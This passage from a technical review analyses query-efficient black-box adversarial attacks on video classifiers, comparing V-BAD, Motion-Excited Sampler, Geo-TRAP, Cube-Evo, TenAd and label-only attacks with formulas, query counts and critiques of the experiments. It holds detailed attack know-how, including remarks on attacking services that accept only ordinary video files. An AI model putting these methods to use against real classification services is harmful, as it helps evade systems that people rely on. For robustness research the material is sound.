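|---|---|---|---|
| Full V-BAD | 49,797 | 100% | 49,797 |
| One image model instead of three | 57,361 | 100% | 57,361 |
| Random directions | 107,499 | 95% | about 117,000 |
| Constant direction, +1 everywhere | 51,786 | 70% | about 126,000 |
| Random groups instead of a grid | 77,881 | 100% | 77,881 |
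| Finite differences instead of NES | 61,585 | 70% | about 133,000 |

With so few clips, the 13% gap between using one image model and using three could easily be due to chance, but the gap between either version and random directions is much less likely to be.

The constant direction needs almost as few queries on average as the full method when failed attacks are excluded, but the gap widens when they are included. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it gets stuck in local optima. This is plausible because the grid never moves, so a constant direction can only brighten or darken whole patches, however many steps the attack takes. The image models give a new pattern at each step, so the changes can build up into finer detail.

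Replacing the grid with random groups raised the query count by more than half. The patent's explanation is that patterns from image models tend to be consistent within small areas, which random groups break up. The grid also has the same patches from one step to the next, so the attack can keep correcting the same places.

The comparison with finite differences is less informative. Finite differences need at least one query per patch, so Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of patches until both estimators used a similar number of queries per step. With about 48 queries per step, finite differences could use only a few dozen patches for the whole clip, while NES used 2,048. The coarse patches may therefore have contributed to the poor result as much as the estimator did.

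### How closely the estimates follow the gradient

Jiang and colleagues also compared the patterns with the true gradient, using 20 runs on each of 50 clips from UCF-101. The average cosines were tiny:

| Pattern | Before any queries | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Image models, corrected in a grid (V-BAD) | −0.00027 | 0.00466 |
| Constant direction, corrected in random groups | 0.00007 | 0.00348 |
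| Random directions, corrected pixel by pixel | −0.00002 | 0.00303 |

The measured pixel-wise cosine is within about 5% of the 0.0032 that the √(q/d) rule predicts for 48 directions (96 queries in pairs) and 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. The clips had 32 frames, but Jiang and colleagues don't give the frame size, so the close match depends on assuming 224 × 224, the usual input size for I3D. For 112 × 112 frames, the prediction would be 0.0063. Ranking the losses discards some information, which would push the measured value slightly below the prediction.

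The image models' cosine of −0.00027 is more surprising. The patent calls it "opposite to our design" and suggests a large gap between image and video models as the reason. The minus sign is harmless because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, an attacker can simply reverse a direction that has a negative cosine. But their analysis also finds that a direction is worse than a random one when its squared cosine is below about 1/d, which for a clip of this size means a cosine below 0.00046 in magnitude. If the image models' pattern had a cosine of −0.00027 on every clip, an attacker would do better to leave it out than to use it whole.

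V-BAD, however, corrects the pattern patch by patch. As in the four-value example, a pattern can be nearly perpendicular to the gradient over the whole clip and still be useful inside each patch, pointing with the gradient in some patches and against it in others. Averaging the cosine over clips hides even more of this alignment, since positive and negative values cancel.

The corrected cosine gives a rough estimate of s, the share of the gradient's squared length that the patch directions can reproduce. Setting the square of 0.00466 equal to sq/m, with q = 24 and m = 2,048 patches, gives an s of about 0.19%. Random patterns in the same patches would capture m/d, or 0.04%. The image models' patterns therefore capture about 4.4 times as much, which makes them about twice as well aligned with the gradient inside a typical patch. Even so, knowing all 2,048 weights perfectly would raise the cosine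 to only 0.043.

Cosines this small are normal for successful attacks on video. *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) measured four other ways of estimating the gradient on UCF-101, not including V-BAD, and found average cosines between about 0.0007 and 0.0026.

The cosines also predict how many queries V-BAD should save. It reaches a higher cosine than the pixel-wise baseline with half the queries, so its squared cosine per query is 4.7 times as large. To first order, the attack should therefore need 4.7 times fewer queries. The measured ratio for untargeted attacks on I3D with UCF-101 was 3.2, which is reasonably close for such a simple calculation. For targeted attacks, it was only 1.7. Part of this shortfall is probably because the attack shrinks the bound cautiously, and it needs many small reductions even with a better gradient estimate.

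### Where the saving comes from

Jiang and colleagues present V-BAD as a way to estimate a few thousand weights instead of millions of pixel values. Their ablation suggests that this reduction alone saves almost no queries. With random directions inside the patches, the attack estimated 2,048 weights per step and still needed 107,499 queries, about as many as the pixel-wise attack on I3D (104,986). The two figures come from different sets of clips, but the theory predicts the same result. A random set of 2,048 directions contains on average only 2,048/d of the gradient's squared length, where d is the number of pixel values, so the lower coverage exactly cancels the benefit of estimating fewer weights.

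An experiment on images supports this. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) restricted a bandit attack to randomly chosen directions on small images of 3,072 values, with a cap of 2,000 queries. With 2,000 directions, the failure rate was about 10%, similar to that of the unrestricted attack, and beyond 500 directions neither the failure rate nor the number of queries changed much. Directions taken from the gradients of other classifiers captured more of the true gradient than random ones and led to fewer failures. On ImageNet, a full attack built on this idea needed an average of 462 queries against one network, compared with 887 for the bandit method with tiles. The other classifiers were trained to recognise the same kinds of object as the target, a closer match than in V-BAD, which uses models trained on photographs to attack classifiers of actions.

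The saving must therefore come from the patterns inside the patches, but those patterns don't have to come from image models. On I3D, the random-group baseline, which uses no image model, achieved between 69 and 84% of V-BAD's saving over the pixel-wise attack in targeted attacks. It is unclear why it does so well. Constant values in random groups should align with the gradient no better than noise unless the gradient points towards brightening or darkening the clip as a whole. If the baseline used 48 queries per estimate, as V-BAD did, noise would give a cosine of 0.0022, well below the measured 0.0035. The gradient may point strongly towards brightening in some clips and darkening in others, which would cancel out when the constant direction's alignment is averaged over clips. The pixel-wise attack may also have been at a disadvantage in the targeted procedure because it used more queries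 per step, and progress there depends partly on how many times the attacker can try to shrink the bound.

The image models made a much larger difference on CNN+LSTM. In targeted attacks, the random groups achieved only 16 to 20% of V-BAD's saving, and V-BAD's untargeted attack on UCF-101 needed 16 times fewer queries than the pixel-wise one. CNN+LSTM extracts features from each frame with ResNet-101, an ImageNet-trained image network closely related to the attacker's ResNet-50. The patent also attributes the difference to this similarity, because patterns transfer better between similar networks. An attacker who knows or guesses that a video service uses a standard image network can therefore expect V-BAD to save far more queries than it would against a network whose filters span space and time.

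## Noise shaped by motion, geometric transformations, blocks and low-rank factors

Later attacks drop V-BAD's image classifiers and impose a structure on the noise directly. The Motion-Excited Sampler (2020) derives this structure from the movement in the clip, Geo-TRAP (2021) from random shifts and changes of scale, Cube-Evo (2023) from blocks, and TenAd (2025) from a product of four short lists of numbers. The reported number of queries for an untargeted attack fell from thousands to 22 over those five years, but the 22-query attack has no perturbation bound.

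### When shared noise saves queries

Most of these attacks apply the same noise to a group of n pixel values, as the bandit method does with tiles. The number of queries this saves depends on how closely the gradient entries in the group agree.

Let ρ be the average product of two different gradient entries in the same group, divided by the average squared entry. Sharing the noise multiplies the expected squared cosine between a noise pattern and the gradient by

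$$1+(n-1)\rho,$$

and to first order the number of queries falls by the same factor. A block of 16 × 16 pixels in one colour channel has n = 256, so even a ρ of 0.01 would reduce the queries 3.55 times. If ρ is negative, shared noise is worse than independent noise.

An attacker can't compute ρ without the gradient, so each method amounts to a guess about which pixels belong together.

### The Motion-Excited Sampler

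Zhang and colleagues guessed that pixels belong together if they move together. Their attack needs a motion map, which gives the horizontal and vertical movement of every pixel. The attacker can get this map from two sources, without any queries. The first is the compressed video file, which saves space by storing only some frames in full and describing the others partly by motion vectors that record where each block of pixels came from. Zhang and colleagues trace these vectors back over intervals of 12 frames and keep one map per interval. The second source is optical flow, an estimate of each pixel's movement that the attacker computes from the frames.

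The attacker draws one frame of random noise, r, and uses the motion map m to build the shaped noise r_s:

$$(u,v)=m[x,y],\qquad r_s[x,y]=r[u,v].$$

Each pixel's movement gives the coordinates for looking up its noise value. In the following made-up example, the frame has nine pixels, and an object in the lower right corner moves two pixels right and one down. Rows and columns are numbered from 0.

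| Row | Movement (right, down) | Random noise | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) (0,0) (0,0) | 0.4, −1.1, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| 1 | (0,0) (2,1) (2,1) | −0.3, 0.9, −0.6 | 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 |
| 2 | (0,0) (2,1) (2,1) | 1.2, −0.8, 0.1 | 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 |

All four of the object's pixels take the value at row 1, column 2, which is −0.6. The background doesn't move, so it takes the value at (0,0), leaving two independent numbers instead of nine.

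Here a pixel's noise value depends only on its movement, not its position, so pixels that move alike get the same value wherever they are. In footage from a fixed camera, the whole still background brightens or darkens together. Ordinary warping would instead add the movement to the pixel's position, which would slide the noise across the frame.

For each frame, the attacker picks a map at random from the clip's set and picks again every ten iterations. A frame near the start of the clip may therefore get a map of the movements near the end.

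The rest of the attack is the bandit method. After the two queries that update the gradient estimate, the attacker moves every pixel value by 0.025 according to the sign of the estimate, then uses a third query to check whether the label has changed. The perturbation bound for untargeted attacks is 0.03, so a value reaches its limit after two steps in the same direction and can reach the opposite limit in three more. After the first few iterations, the attack mostly switches pixel values between these two limits. The cap of 60,000 queries allows 20,000 iterations.

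Zhang and colleagues attacked one clip from each UCF-101 class. Their two targets were I3D and TSN2D, a version of TSN built on a two-dimensional image network. The average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets, was:

| Method | I3D | TSN2D |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 23,531 (69.2%) | 41,328 (34.7%) |
| Bandit | 10,590 (89.1%) | 24,890 (66.3%) |
| V-BAD | 8,819 (97.0%) | 17,638 (91.1%) |
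| Motion-Excited Sampler, optical flow | 6,101 (96.0%) | 6,598 (97.0%) |
| Motion-Excited Sampler, motion vectors | 4,748 (98.0%) | 5,353 (99.0%) |

These averages count every failed clip as 60,000 queries, which explains most of the NES figures. The bandit row is the fairest baseline because that method uses the same estimator without the motion maps. On I3D, more than two thirds of the drop from 23,531 to 4,748 queries comes from switching to the bandit estimator, and the motion maps account for the rest.

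On other datasets, attacks on I3D that used motion vectors needed 14% fewer queries than the bandit method with HMDB-51, 27% fewer with Kinetics-400 and 39% fewer with Something-Something V2. The attack on Something-Something V2 averaged 592 queries. I3D classified just 50% of that dataset's clips correctly, and Zhang and colleagues observed that attacks on less accurate models tended to need fewer queries. In targeted attacks on Something-Something V2, their method needed fewer than 25,000 queries, while V-BAD needed 71,791 on I3D and 52,182 on TSN2D.

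The choice of loss mattered about as much as the motion maps. On 30 UCF-101 clips, the attack on I3D took 6,876 queries with a logit-based loss, 13,217 with a probability-based loss and 17,362 with the standard cross-entropy loss. The differences were much smaller on Kinetics-400, where the same losses took 2,423, 3,089 and 3,452 queries respectively.

### Does the movement itself help?

To find out why the motion maps worked, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with four alternatives. Two use no map, and the attacker either draws independent noise for each frame or repeats one frame of noise throughout the clip. The other two keep the lookup rule but use artificial maps. Both have zeros wherever the real map does, so they preserve the outline of whatever is moving. Inside that outline, one map has random movements of up to 50 pixels and the other has consecutive numbers running from left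 to right and top to bottom.

| Noise | I3D, UCF-101 | TSN2D, UCF-101 | I3D, Kinetics-400 | TSN2D, Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in each frame | 15,798 | 30,337 | 11,416 | 15,966 |
| Repeated in every frame | 22,908 | 16,620 | 8,258 | 8,392 |
| Artificial map, random | 13,773 | 17,718 | 10,250 | 9,166 |
| Artificial map, counting | 11,471 | 17,116 | 8,610 | 8,429 |
| The clip's own motion | 6,876 | 8,399 | 3,089 | 2,494 |

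The UCF-101 columns cover only 30 clips, so a single failure can raise an average by as much as 2,000 queries. On the 80 Kinetics-400 clips, the real maps needed about a third as many queries as the best alternative. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Repeating the same noise across frames tests whether the gradient at a given pixel stays the same from frame to frame. If it did, repeating the noise over T frames would reduce the number of queries by a factor of T. The measured factor was at most 1.9, and on I3D with UCF-101 repeated noise did worse than independent noise, so gradients at the same position in different frames evidently have little in common.

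Zhang and colleagues concluded from the artificial maps that the pattern of movement is the key factor, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A real motion map assigns the same movement to large areas, so the noise is uniform within each area. The artificial maps assign different movements to neighbouring pixels, which removes this coarse texture as well as the correct movement, and either loss could explain the extra queries. A motion map from an unrelated clip would have been a better control, because it would keep the coarse texture and remove only the match with the attacked clip.

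Several of Zhang and colleagues' other results suggest that the texture matters more. Motion vectors describe movement in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and are less precise than optical flow, yet attacks using them needed fewer queries in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the clearer regions that the blocks produce. Choosing the maps at random also scrambles the order of the movements, but the attack apparently still works.

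Compared with the bandit method, motion vectors saved 44 to 80% of the queries on TSN2D but only 14 to 55% on I3D, and the saving was larger on TSN2D for all four datasets. This is evidence against the idea that the shaped noise works by disrupting the detection of movement, because TSN2D merges the scores of separately processed snippets and so has little means of detecting movement from one part of a clip to another. A simpler explanation is that a motion map roughly separates objects from their background, and that gradient entries within an object tend to agree.

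### Geo-TRAP

Li and colleagues questioned whether the clip's own motion is the right guide, since an effective perturbation need not move the way the clip does. Their attack, Geo-TRAP, also draws a single frame of noise, but it gives each frame of the clip a randomly shifted and rescaled copy. The noise value at position (u, v) moves to position (p, q), where

$$p = a_t u + b_t,\qquad q = a_t v + c_t.$$

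The scale a_t and the shifts b_t and c_t are drawn at random, separately for each frame t. With a scale of 2 and shifts of 10 and 0, the noise value at (3, 4) moves to (16, 8). At that scale, each noise value covers a 2 × 2 pixel block. A scale of 0.5 shrinks the noise to a quarter of the frame's area and leaves the rest of the frame unchanged.

Independent noise for a clip of T frames, each with height H, width W and C colour channels, takes T·H·W·C random numbers. Geo-TRAP needs H·W·C for the noise frame and three more for each frame of the clip. For 16 frames, that gives:

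| Frame size | Independent noise (T·H·W·C) | Geo-TRAP (H·W·C + 3T) |
|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 602,112 | 37,680 |
| 224 × 224 | 2,408,448 | 150,576 |

This sixteenfold reduction applies only to each noise pattern, not to the final perturbation, although Li and colleagues present it as the source of the saving. Geo-TRAP uses the same bandit estimator as the Motion-Excited Sampler and draws a new noise frame and new transformations for every update. The running estimate adds up hundreds of these patterns, and a sum of differently transformed frames is not itself a transformed frame, so over time the estimate can take almost any form. The attack saves queries only if its patterns align better with the gradient than plain noise does.

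Li and colleagues measured the cosine between the estimated and true gradients at the first step of attacks on 1,000 clips. Geo-TRAP had the highest average cosine and the Motion-Excited Sampler came second, ahead of repeated and independent noise.

They then compared the two attacks on four classifiers, using 16-frame clips and a perturbation bound of 10 levels out of 255 (about 0.039). They capped untargeted attacks at 60,000 queries and targeted ones at 200,000. They took the step sizes from Zhang and colleagues instead of tuning them to favour their own attack. The averages again include failed clips.

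| Classifier and dataset | Untargeted, Motion-Excited Sampler | Untargeted, Geo-TRAP | Targeted, Motion-Excited Sampler | Targeted, Geo-TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, Jester | 4,549 | 1,602 | 26,704 | 6,198 |
| SlowFast, Jester | 1,906 | 521 | 33,087 | 7,788 |
| TPN, Jester | 6,269 | 3,315 | 63,721 | 41,294 |
| I3D, Jester | 3,029 | 1,599 | 39,037 | 19,542 |
| C3D, UCF-101 | 14,336 | 11,490 | 100,467 | 71,820 |
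| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 4,673 | 1,547 | 57,126 | 21,878 |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 20,369 | 17,716 | 151,409 | 141,629 |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 7,400 | 4,887 | 96,498 | 76,708 |

Geo-TRAP needed fewer queries in all 16 comparisons. The reduction ranged from 77% for targeted attacks on C3D with Jester to 6% for targeted attacks on TPN with UCF-101, where most attacks by either method failed.

Li and colleagues also repeated one targeted attack five times, on I3D with Jester and a bound of 16 levels. Geo-TRAP averaged between 5,758 and 11,782 queries per run, and the Motion-Excited Sampler between 20,290 and 25,312. The gap between the methods is well outside this variation, but a difference of 10 or 20% between two single runs could easily be due to chance. Few papers in the field report repeated runs.

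The lower query counts did not come from more visible noise. For untargeted attacks on C3D with Jester, Li and colleagues measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the most distorted frame in each clip. This ratio falls as a frame departs further from the original. It averaged 28.3 decibels for Geo-TRAP and 28.6 for the Motion-Excited Sampler. If every pixel value in a frame moved by the 10-level limit, the ratio would be 28.1, so both attacks push nearly all the values in the most distorted frame that far.

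The first-order theory predicts that doubling the bound ε cuts the number of queries by a factor of four, and the Geo-TRAP tests with different bounds provide a rare check on this. The attack fooled C3D, SlowFast and I3D on every Jester clip, so failures don't distort the average query counts. When the bound rose from 8 to 16 levels, the average fell from 553 to 137 queries on SlowFast (a factor of 4.0), from 2,312 to 551 on I3D (4.2) and from 2,614 to 311 on C3D (8.4).

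### Why three warp parameters beat six

Geo-TRAP can use other transformations too. A similarity transformation adds rotation and takes four parameters per frame. An affine transformation takes six and can also stretch the noise in one direction or slant it. Li and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with each, and with scaling and translation separately:

| Transformation | Parameters per frame | SlowFast, Jester | I3D, Jester | SlowFast, UCF-101 | I3D, UCF-101 |
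|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1 | 325 | 1,239 | 1,510 | 3,755 |
| Translation | 2 | 1,316 | 3,943 | 3,959 | 9,078 |
| Scaling and translation | 3 | 521 | 1,599 | 1,547 | 4,887 |
| Similarity | 4 | 532 | 1,629 | 1,489 | 5,694 |
| Affine | 6 | 1,057 | 2,679 | 3,088 | 8,291 |

Including the attacks on C3D and TPN and the targeted attacks on Jester, there were 12 tests. The three-parameter version beat the six-parameter one in all of them. (For TPN with Jester, a chart in the main paper gives lower query counts than the supplement, but in the same order.)

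Li and colleagues believe the additional parameters enlarge the search space unnecessarily, but the results don't fit that explanation well. Three more parameters per frame add 48 to a total of 37,680, an increase of about 0.1%, while the number of queries on SlowFast doubled. Translation alone uses two parameters per frame, yet needed more queries than the affine version in every test.

The better versions all scale the noise uniformly. When scaling enlarges the noise, each noise value spreads over a square block, so neighbouring pixels, which tend to have similar gradient entries, change together. A random affine transformation often stretches the noise in one direction and squeezes it in another, which produces thin strips instead of blocks. Translation moves the noise but doesn't make its texture coarser. Scaling alone needed fewer queries than scaling with translation in 9 of the 12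 tests, although some of those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### What remains unsettled about motion

Geo-TRAP's results show that an attacker doesn't need the clip's own motion. Even translation alone, which uses no information from the clip, beat the Motion-Excited Sampler in 9 of 12 tests with the same bound and caps. All three exceptions were on I3D. The sampler's motion maps may suit some networks better than others, but three tests on a single network are weak evidence.

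The results do not show that Geo-TRAP's gains come from structure across frames. Li and colleagues suggest that noise with a temporal structure is more likely to disrupt the motion in a video. But Geo-TRAP draws each frame's scale and shifts independently, so its noise jumps between frames instead of moving smoothly. The frames share only the same underlying noise, which is also true of repeated noise, yet repeated noise aligns less closely with the gradient.

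Two further controls would separate the effect of time from that of texture. The first would draw new noise for every frame and enlarge it at random. If it matched Geo-TRAP, sharing noise between frames would not matter. The second would enlarge a single noise frame and repeat it unchanged, to test whether variation between frames helps. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran these controls or tested whether coarse noise that follows a moving object would do better than either method. Such noise is a natural candidate because the gradient may well move with the object even if it changes at a fixed position.

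The best-supported explanation is that coarse noise saves queries because nearby gradient entries are similar. Tiles also exploit this similarity, but both video papers compared their attacks with untiled, independent noise. Tiles alone may therefore provide part of the improvement that the papers attribute to motion or geometric structure.

### Cube-Evo

*Cube-Evo* (Zhan, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides the clip into cubes, which are blocks that span several frames and an area of each frame, and searches for the perturbation with an evolutionary algorithm. The design is based on the observations that video classifiers are sensitive to high-frequency perturbations, which change abruptly from one pixel to the next, and that the shape of a perturbation matters. A uniform block combines the coarse texture of the earlier methods with abrupt changes at its borders.

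An evolutionary search generally works without a gradient estimate. The attacker submits a candidate perturbation, changes some of its parameters at random, submits the new version, keeps whichever has the better loss, and repeats this over many rounds. The method uses the scores only to pick the better candidate, so it wastes much of the information in them, but it can make large changes where a gradient estimate would be misleading. It becomes inefficient with hundreds of thousands of parameters because most random changes then do almost nothing. Using cubes keeps the number manageable. For example, cubes of 4 frames and 14 × 14 pixels would divide a 16-frame clip of 112 × 112 pixels into 256 cubes, or 768 parameters if each cube had one value per colour channel.

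Averaged over several classifiers on UCF-101 and Jester, Cube-Evo needed 1.6 times fewer queries than Geo-TRAP for untargeted attacks and 2.9 times fewer for targeted ones, and its success rate was 13% higher. Geo-TRAP's results varied more than thirtyfold between classifiers and datasets, so an attacker can't assume the same ratio on a particular target. The comparison supports the view that an attack can do without the clip's motion. But the two attacks differ in both the shape of the noise and the search method, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the reduction in queries comes from the cubes.

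### TenAd

*TenAd* reduces the number of parameters much further. The attacker writes the whole perturbation as a product of four lists of numbers, one each for the rows, columns, colour channels and frames:

$$E[i,j,c,t]=\lambda\,a_i\,b_j\,k_c\,f_t.$$

Here λ sets the overall strength. If λ is 1 and the values for a point's row, column, colour channel and frame are −1, 2, 1 and 0.5, the change at that point is −1 × 2 × 1 × 0.5 = −1. An array of this form is a rank-1 tensor, and it looks like a pattern of crossed stripes that changes only in strength and sign from frame to frame.

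For 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, the lists have 112, 112, 3 and 16 entries, a total of 243 parameters, compared with 602,112 for an unrestricted perturbation. Summing several such products would allow more complicated patterns, with each product adding 243 parameters, but one was enough in the experiments.

TenAd uses only the predicted label. For a given pattern, the attacker increases λ to find the smallest strength that changes the label. The attacker then changes one list slightly at random and measures the required strength again to see whether the change brought the boundary closer. After doing this for all four lists, the attacker adjusts them and repeats the process. The starting lists can be random or come from a decomposition of the clip itself, which orders them from its dominant patterns to its fine details and takes no queries.

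In untargeted attacks on C3D, TenAd needed an average of 22.4 queries on HMDB-51 and 22.5 on UCF-101, with success rates of 99.2% and 98.1%. V-BAD needed 68,584 and 71,481 in the same experiments. TenAd's averages are more than 99.9% lower, but several features of the experiment make it hard to accept the comparison as like-for-like.

Most importantly, TenAd does not bound the perturbation. It tries to keep the perturbation small but counts any change of label as a success. On HMDB-51, its average change was 4.6 brightness levels out of 255, against 3.7 for V-BAD. (The paper's larger figure of 73.4 is 16 times that average, evidently a sum over the frames.) A bound would limit the largest change, which can be far above the average because a product of four lists can be very uneven. If the entries in the lists followed a Gaussian distribution, the largest change in a clip of this size would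 typically be around 50 times the average, or more than 200 levels. Smoother lists would give a smaller ratio, but the method does not enforce one.

The stated optimisation problem doesn't restrict pixel values to the valid range either. The paper argues that a large numerical change can be invisible, and gives the example of adding 256 to every value in a clip, which fooled the classifier while the frames looked almost unchanged. Ordinary 8-bit video can't hold such values, so the example works only on a classifier that accepts numbers outside that range. Cutting the values off at 255 would turn the frames white, and letting them wrap around to 0 would restore the original clip.

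The paper's similarity scores can't show that TenAd's changes are harder to see than V-BAD's, because it is unclear what the scores measure. The paper uses the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical frames, and reports 0.39 for TenAd and 0.00008 for V-BAD on HMDB-51. A score near zero normally means that two images have almost nothing in common, which is implausible for V-BAD's average change of fewer than four levels.

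TenAd's average of 22 queries suggests that it does very little searching. Measuring the required strength to within one part in a thousand takes about ten queries if the attacker repeatedly halves the interval. One adjustment of the lists needs five such measurements, one for the current pattern and one for each changed list, or about 50 queries. Twenty-two queries are enough for only two measurements at that precision. Most attacks must therefore have succeeded with something close to the starting pattern, unless the measurements were very coarse.

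Stripes may still be unusually effective against C3D, in which case an attacker would hardly need to search. The perturbations that V-BAD found on UCF-101 clips were very different from stripes and used nearly all the independent patterns that the rows, columns and frames allow. But V-BAD's search didn't favor simple patterns, so simple ones may also work. A test with a fixed ε and valid pixel values would settle whether stripes are unusually effective. Without such a test, TenAd's 22 queries on UCF-101 can't be compared with the 11,490 that Geo-TRAP needed on the same network and dataset, where every pixel value had to stay within 10 levels of the original.

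## Attacks that see only the predicted label

When a service returns only labels, adding faint noise to a clip almost never changes the label. Every loss difference in the NES formula is then zero, and so is the gradient estimate. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the loss in this setting as a step function, flat except where the label changes. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating a score from the labels of many slightly altered copies, which helps explain why their label-only attack needed millions of queries.

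Attacks that need fewer queries work at the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), a paper on images, sorts them into attacks that estimate which way the boundary faces and attacks that shorten the distance to it. Both kinds usually start with an input that already has a wrong label and gradually make it resemble the original. The attacker therefore has an adversarial clip almost from the start, but it may look nothing like the original at first, so a query count means little without the size of the remaining perturbation.

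### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Opt-attack, the method of Cheng, Le and colleagues, replaces the missing score with a distance. Let x be the original clip, y its label and θ a direction in which to change it. The distance to the boundary along θ is

$$g(\theta)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0 : f\Big(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big)\neq y\Big\},$$

where f returns only a label. For a targeted attack, the condition is that f returns the target label. A small change in θ usually changes g only slightly, so g has a slope even though the label has none. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g.

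The attacker uses binary search to measure g, the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction. Suppose the last known distance was 10. In a slightly different direction, the label is still correct at 10 but wrong at 10.1, a distance 1% longer. The boundary lies between the two, and halving the interval seven times locates it to within 0.001. This measurement takes nine queries, two to check the endpoints and seven to halve the interval.

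To estimate the slope of g, the attacker draws 20 random patterns u_i and computes

$$\hat\nabla g=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\frac{g(\theta+\beta u_i)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u_i,$$

where β is a small constant, and then moves θ the opposite way. Each step needs 21 distances, or 189 queries at nine queries each. The differences between distances are tiny, however, so the search often has to be more precise. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, put the cost of one distance at tens of queries. At 20 queries each, a step takes 420, and the attacker must measure further distances to choose the step length. A budget of 30,000 queries would pay for at most 71 steps.

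Sign-OPT tests each pattern with a single query. The attacker submits the clip at the current distance g(θ) in the new direction. If the classifier mislabels it, the boundary is closer in that direction; otherwise, it is farther away. With 420 queries, the attacker can measure one distance and test 400 patterns instead of 20. According to the formula of Ma and colleagues, knowing only whether the distance grows or shrinks keeps about 64% of the estimate's squared cosine, so with 20 times as many patterns it should be about 13 times higher. On images, Cheng, Singh and colleagues measured a five- to tenfold reduction in queries. Later attacks on video apply Opt-attack only to key frames and salient regions.

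### Estimating the gradient at the boundary

An attacker can also estimate the gradient directly from a point on the boundary. There the adversarial label and its nearest rival have equal scores, so even very faint noise decides which one comes out on top. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, add B random patterns to such a point, x_b, one at a time, and compute

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\phi(x_b+\delta u_i)\,u_i,$$

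where φ is +1 if the label is adversarial and −1 if it is not, and δ sets the strength of the noise.

A made-up clip of two values has a true gradient of (2, 1). The patterns (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.8, 0.6) have slopes of 2, −1 and −1, so the labels give them weights of +1, −1 and −1. The weighted average is (0.6, 0.13), and its cosine with the gradient is 0.97. Far from the boundary, all three weights would be equal and the average would contain no information about the gradient. Because a binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, one label usually appears more often than the other. HopSkipJumpAttack subtracts the average weight from each weight to reduce the resulting noise.

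The attack then repeatedly finds the boundary by binary search between the current adversarial input and the original, estimates the gradient there, and steps in the estimated direction, halving the step size until the resulting label is adversarial. The first estimate uses 100 patterns, and this count grows with the square root of the iteration number. At that rate, 30,000 queries are enough for roughly 55 iterations.

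Chen and colleagues proved that the estimate, averaged over unlimited noise patterns, approaches the direction of the true gradient as the noise shrinks. With only 100 patterns and a clip of 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is typically only about 0.01.

A larger input adds few queries to the binary search, which at the recommended precision takes about 26 for a 224 × 224 image and 29 for the clip. The recommended noise is a bigger obstacle. It changes a typical value in the clip by less than 0.000002 on the scale from 0 to 1, so rounding to 8 bits would erase it. Against a service that accepts only ordinary video files, the attacker would need much stronger noise, which makes the estimate less accurate.

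The experiments of Chen and colleagues on ImageNet photographs illustrate why the size of the perturbation matters. They compared their method with Opt-attack and with Boundary Attack, an earlier random walk along the boundary that discards every step that loses the adversarial label. The table converts their median distances for targeted attacks into a root-mean-square change per value, in brightness levels out of 255:

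| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 57.5 | 54.5 | 26.9 |
| Opt-attack | 55.5 | 47.2 | 35.3 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 47.3 | 25.5 | 7.2 |

Opt-attack was ahead of Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but behind it at 20,000. Untargeted attacks got much closer to the original, with HopSkipJumpAttack 6.4 levels away after 1,000 queries and 0.6 after 20,000.

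### The Dynamic Black-box Algorithm

*Generating Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Video Recognition Models* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted boundary gradient estimation to video. Its Dynamic Black-box Algorithm (DBA) needs two clips, the original and a starting clip that already has the label the attacker wants. In the paper's example, the original shows a punch and the starting clip shows a smile.

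Each iteration begins with a blend of the two,

$$x_b=\alpha\,x_{adv}+(1-\alpha)\,x,$$

where x_adv is the current adversarial clip (at first the starting clip). Binary search on α finds the point where "smile" is about to give way to "punch". The attacker then estimates the gradient from labels, as in HopSkipJumpAttack, and moves the blend along it, further into the region labelled "smile". This leaves room for the next binary search to bring the clip closer to the original.

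DBA differs from the image attacks mainly in the length of the step. It multiplies an ordinary step size by

$$\psi(q)=\max\Big(5,\;20-\frac{q}{200}\Big),$$

where q is the number of queries used so far. The multiplier is 20 at the start, 15 after 1,000 queries and 5 from 3,000 queries onwards. Jing and colleagues argue that long steps suit the early stage, when the adversarial clip is far from the original and gradient estimates are fairly accurate.

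A long step can overshoot and produce an invalid sample, meaning a clip without the adversarial label. DBA then multiplies the step by a random number from a Gaussian distribution and repeats this until the clip has the adversarial label again. Each draw shrinks the step by about half on average, much as HopSkipJumpAttack does, but a negative draw also reverses the step's direction. DBA needed 12 queries to recover from an invalid sample with this rule, compared with 125 without it.

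The step multiplier had a much larger effect. In tests by Jing and colleagues with a cap of 400,000 queries, DBA succeeded on 96% of clips with the multiplier and 6% without it. Success means a mean squared error (MSE) of at most 25, which is a root-mean-square change of at most five brightness levels. Jing and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradual adjustment of the step. But the multiplier never falls below 5, and it stays at 5 for more than 99% of the 400,000 queries. Removing it therefore also makes every step at least five times shorter, so most of the benefit may come from longer steps. A test with a constant multiplier of 5 would show whether it does.

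### STDE: patches from another clip

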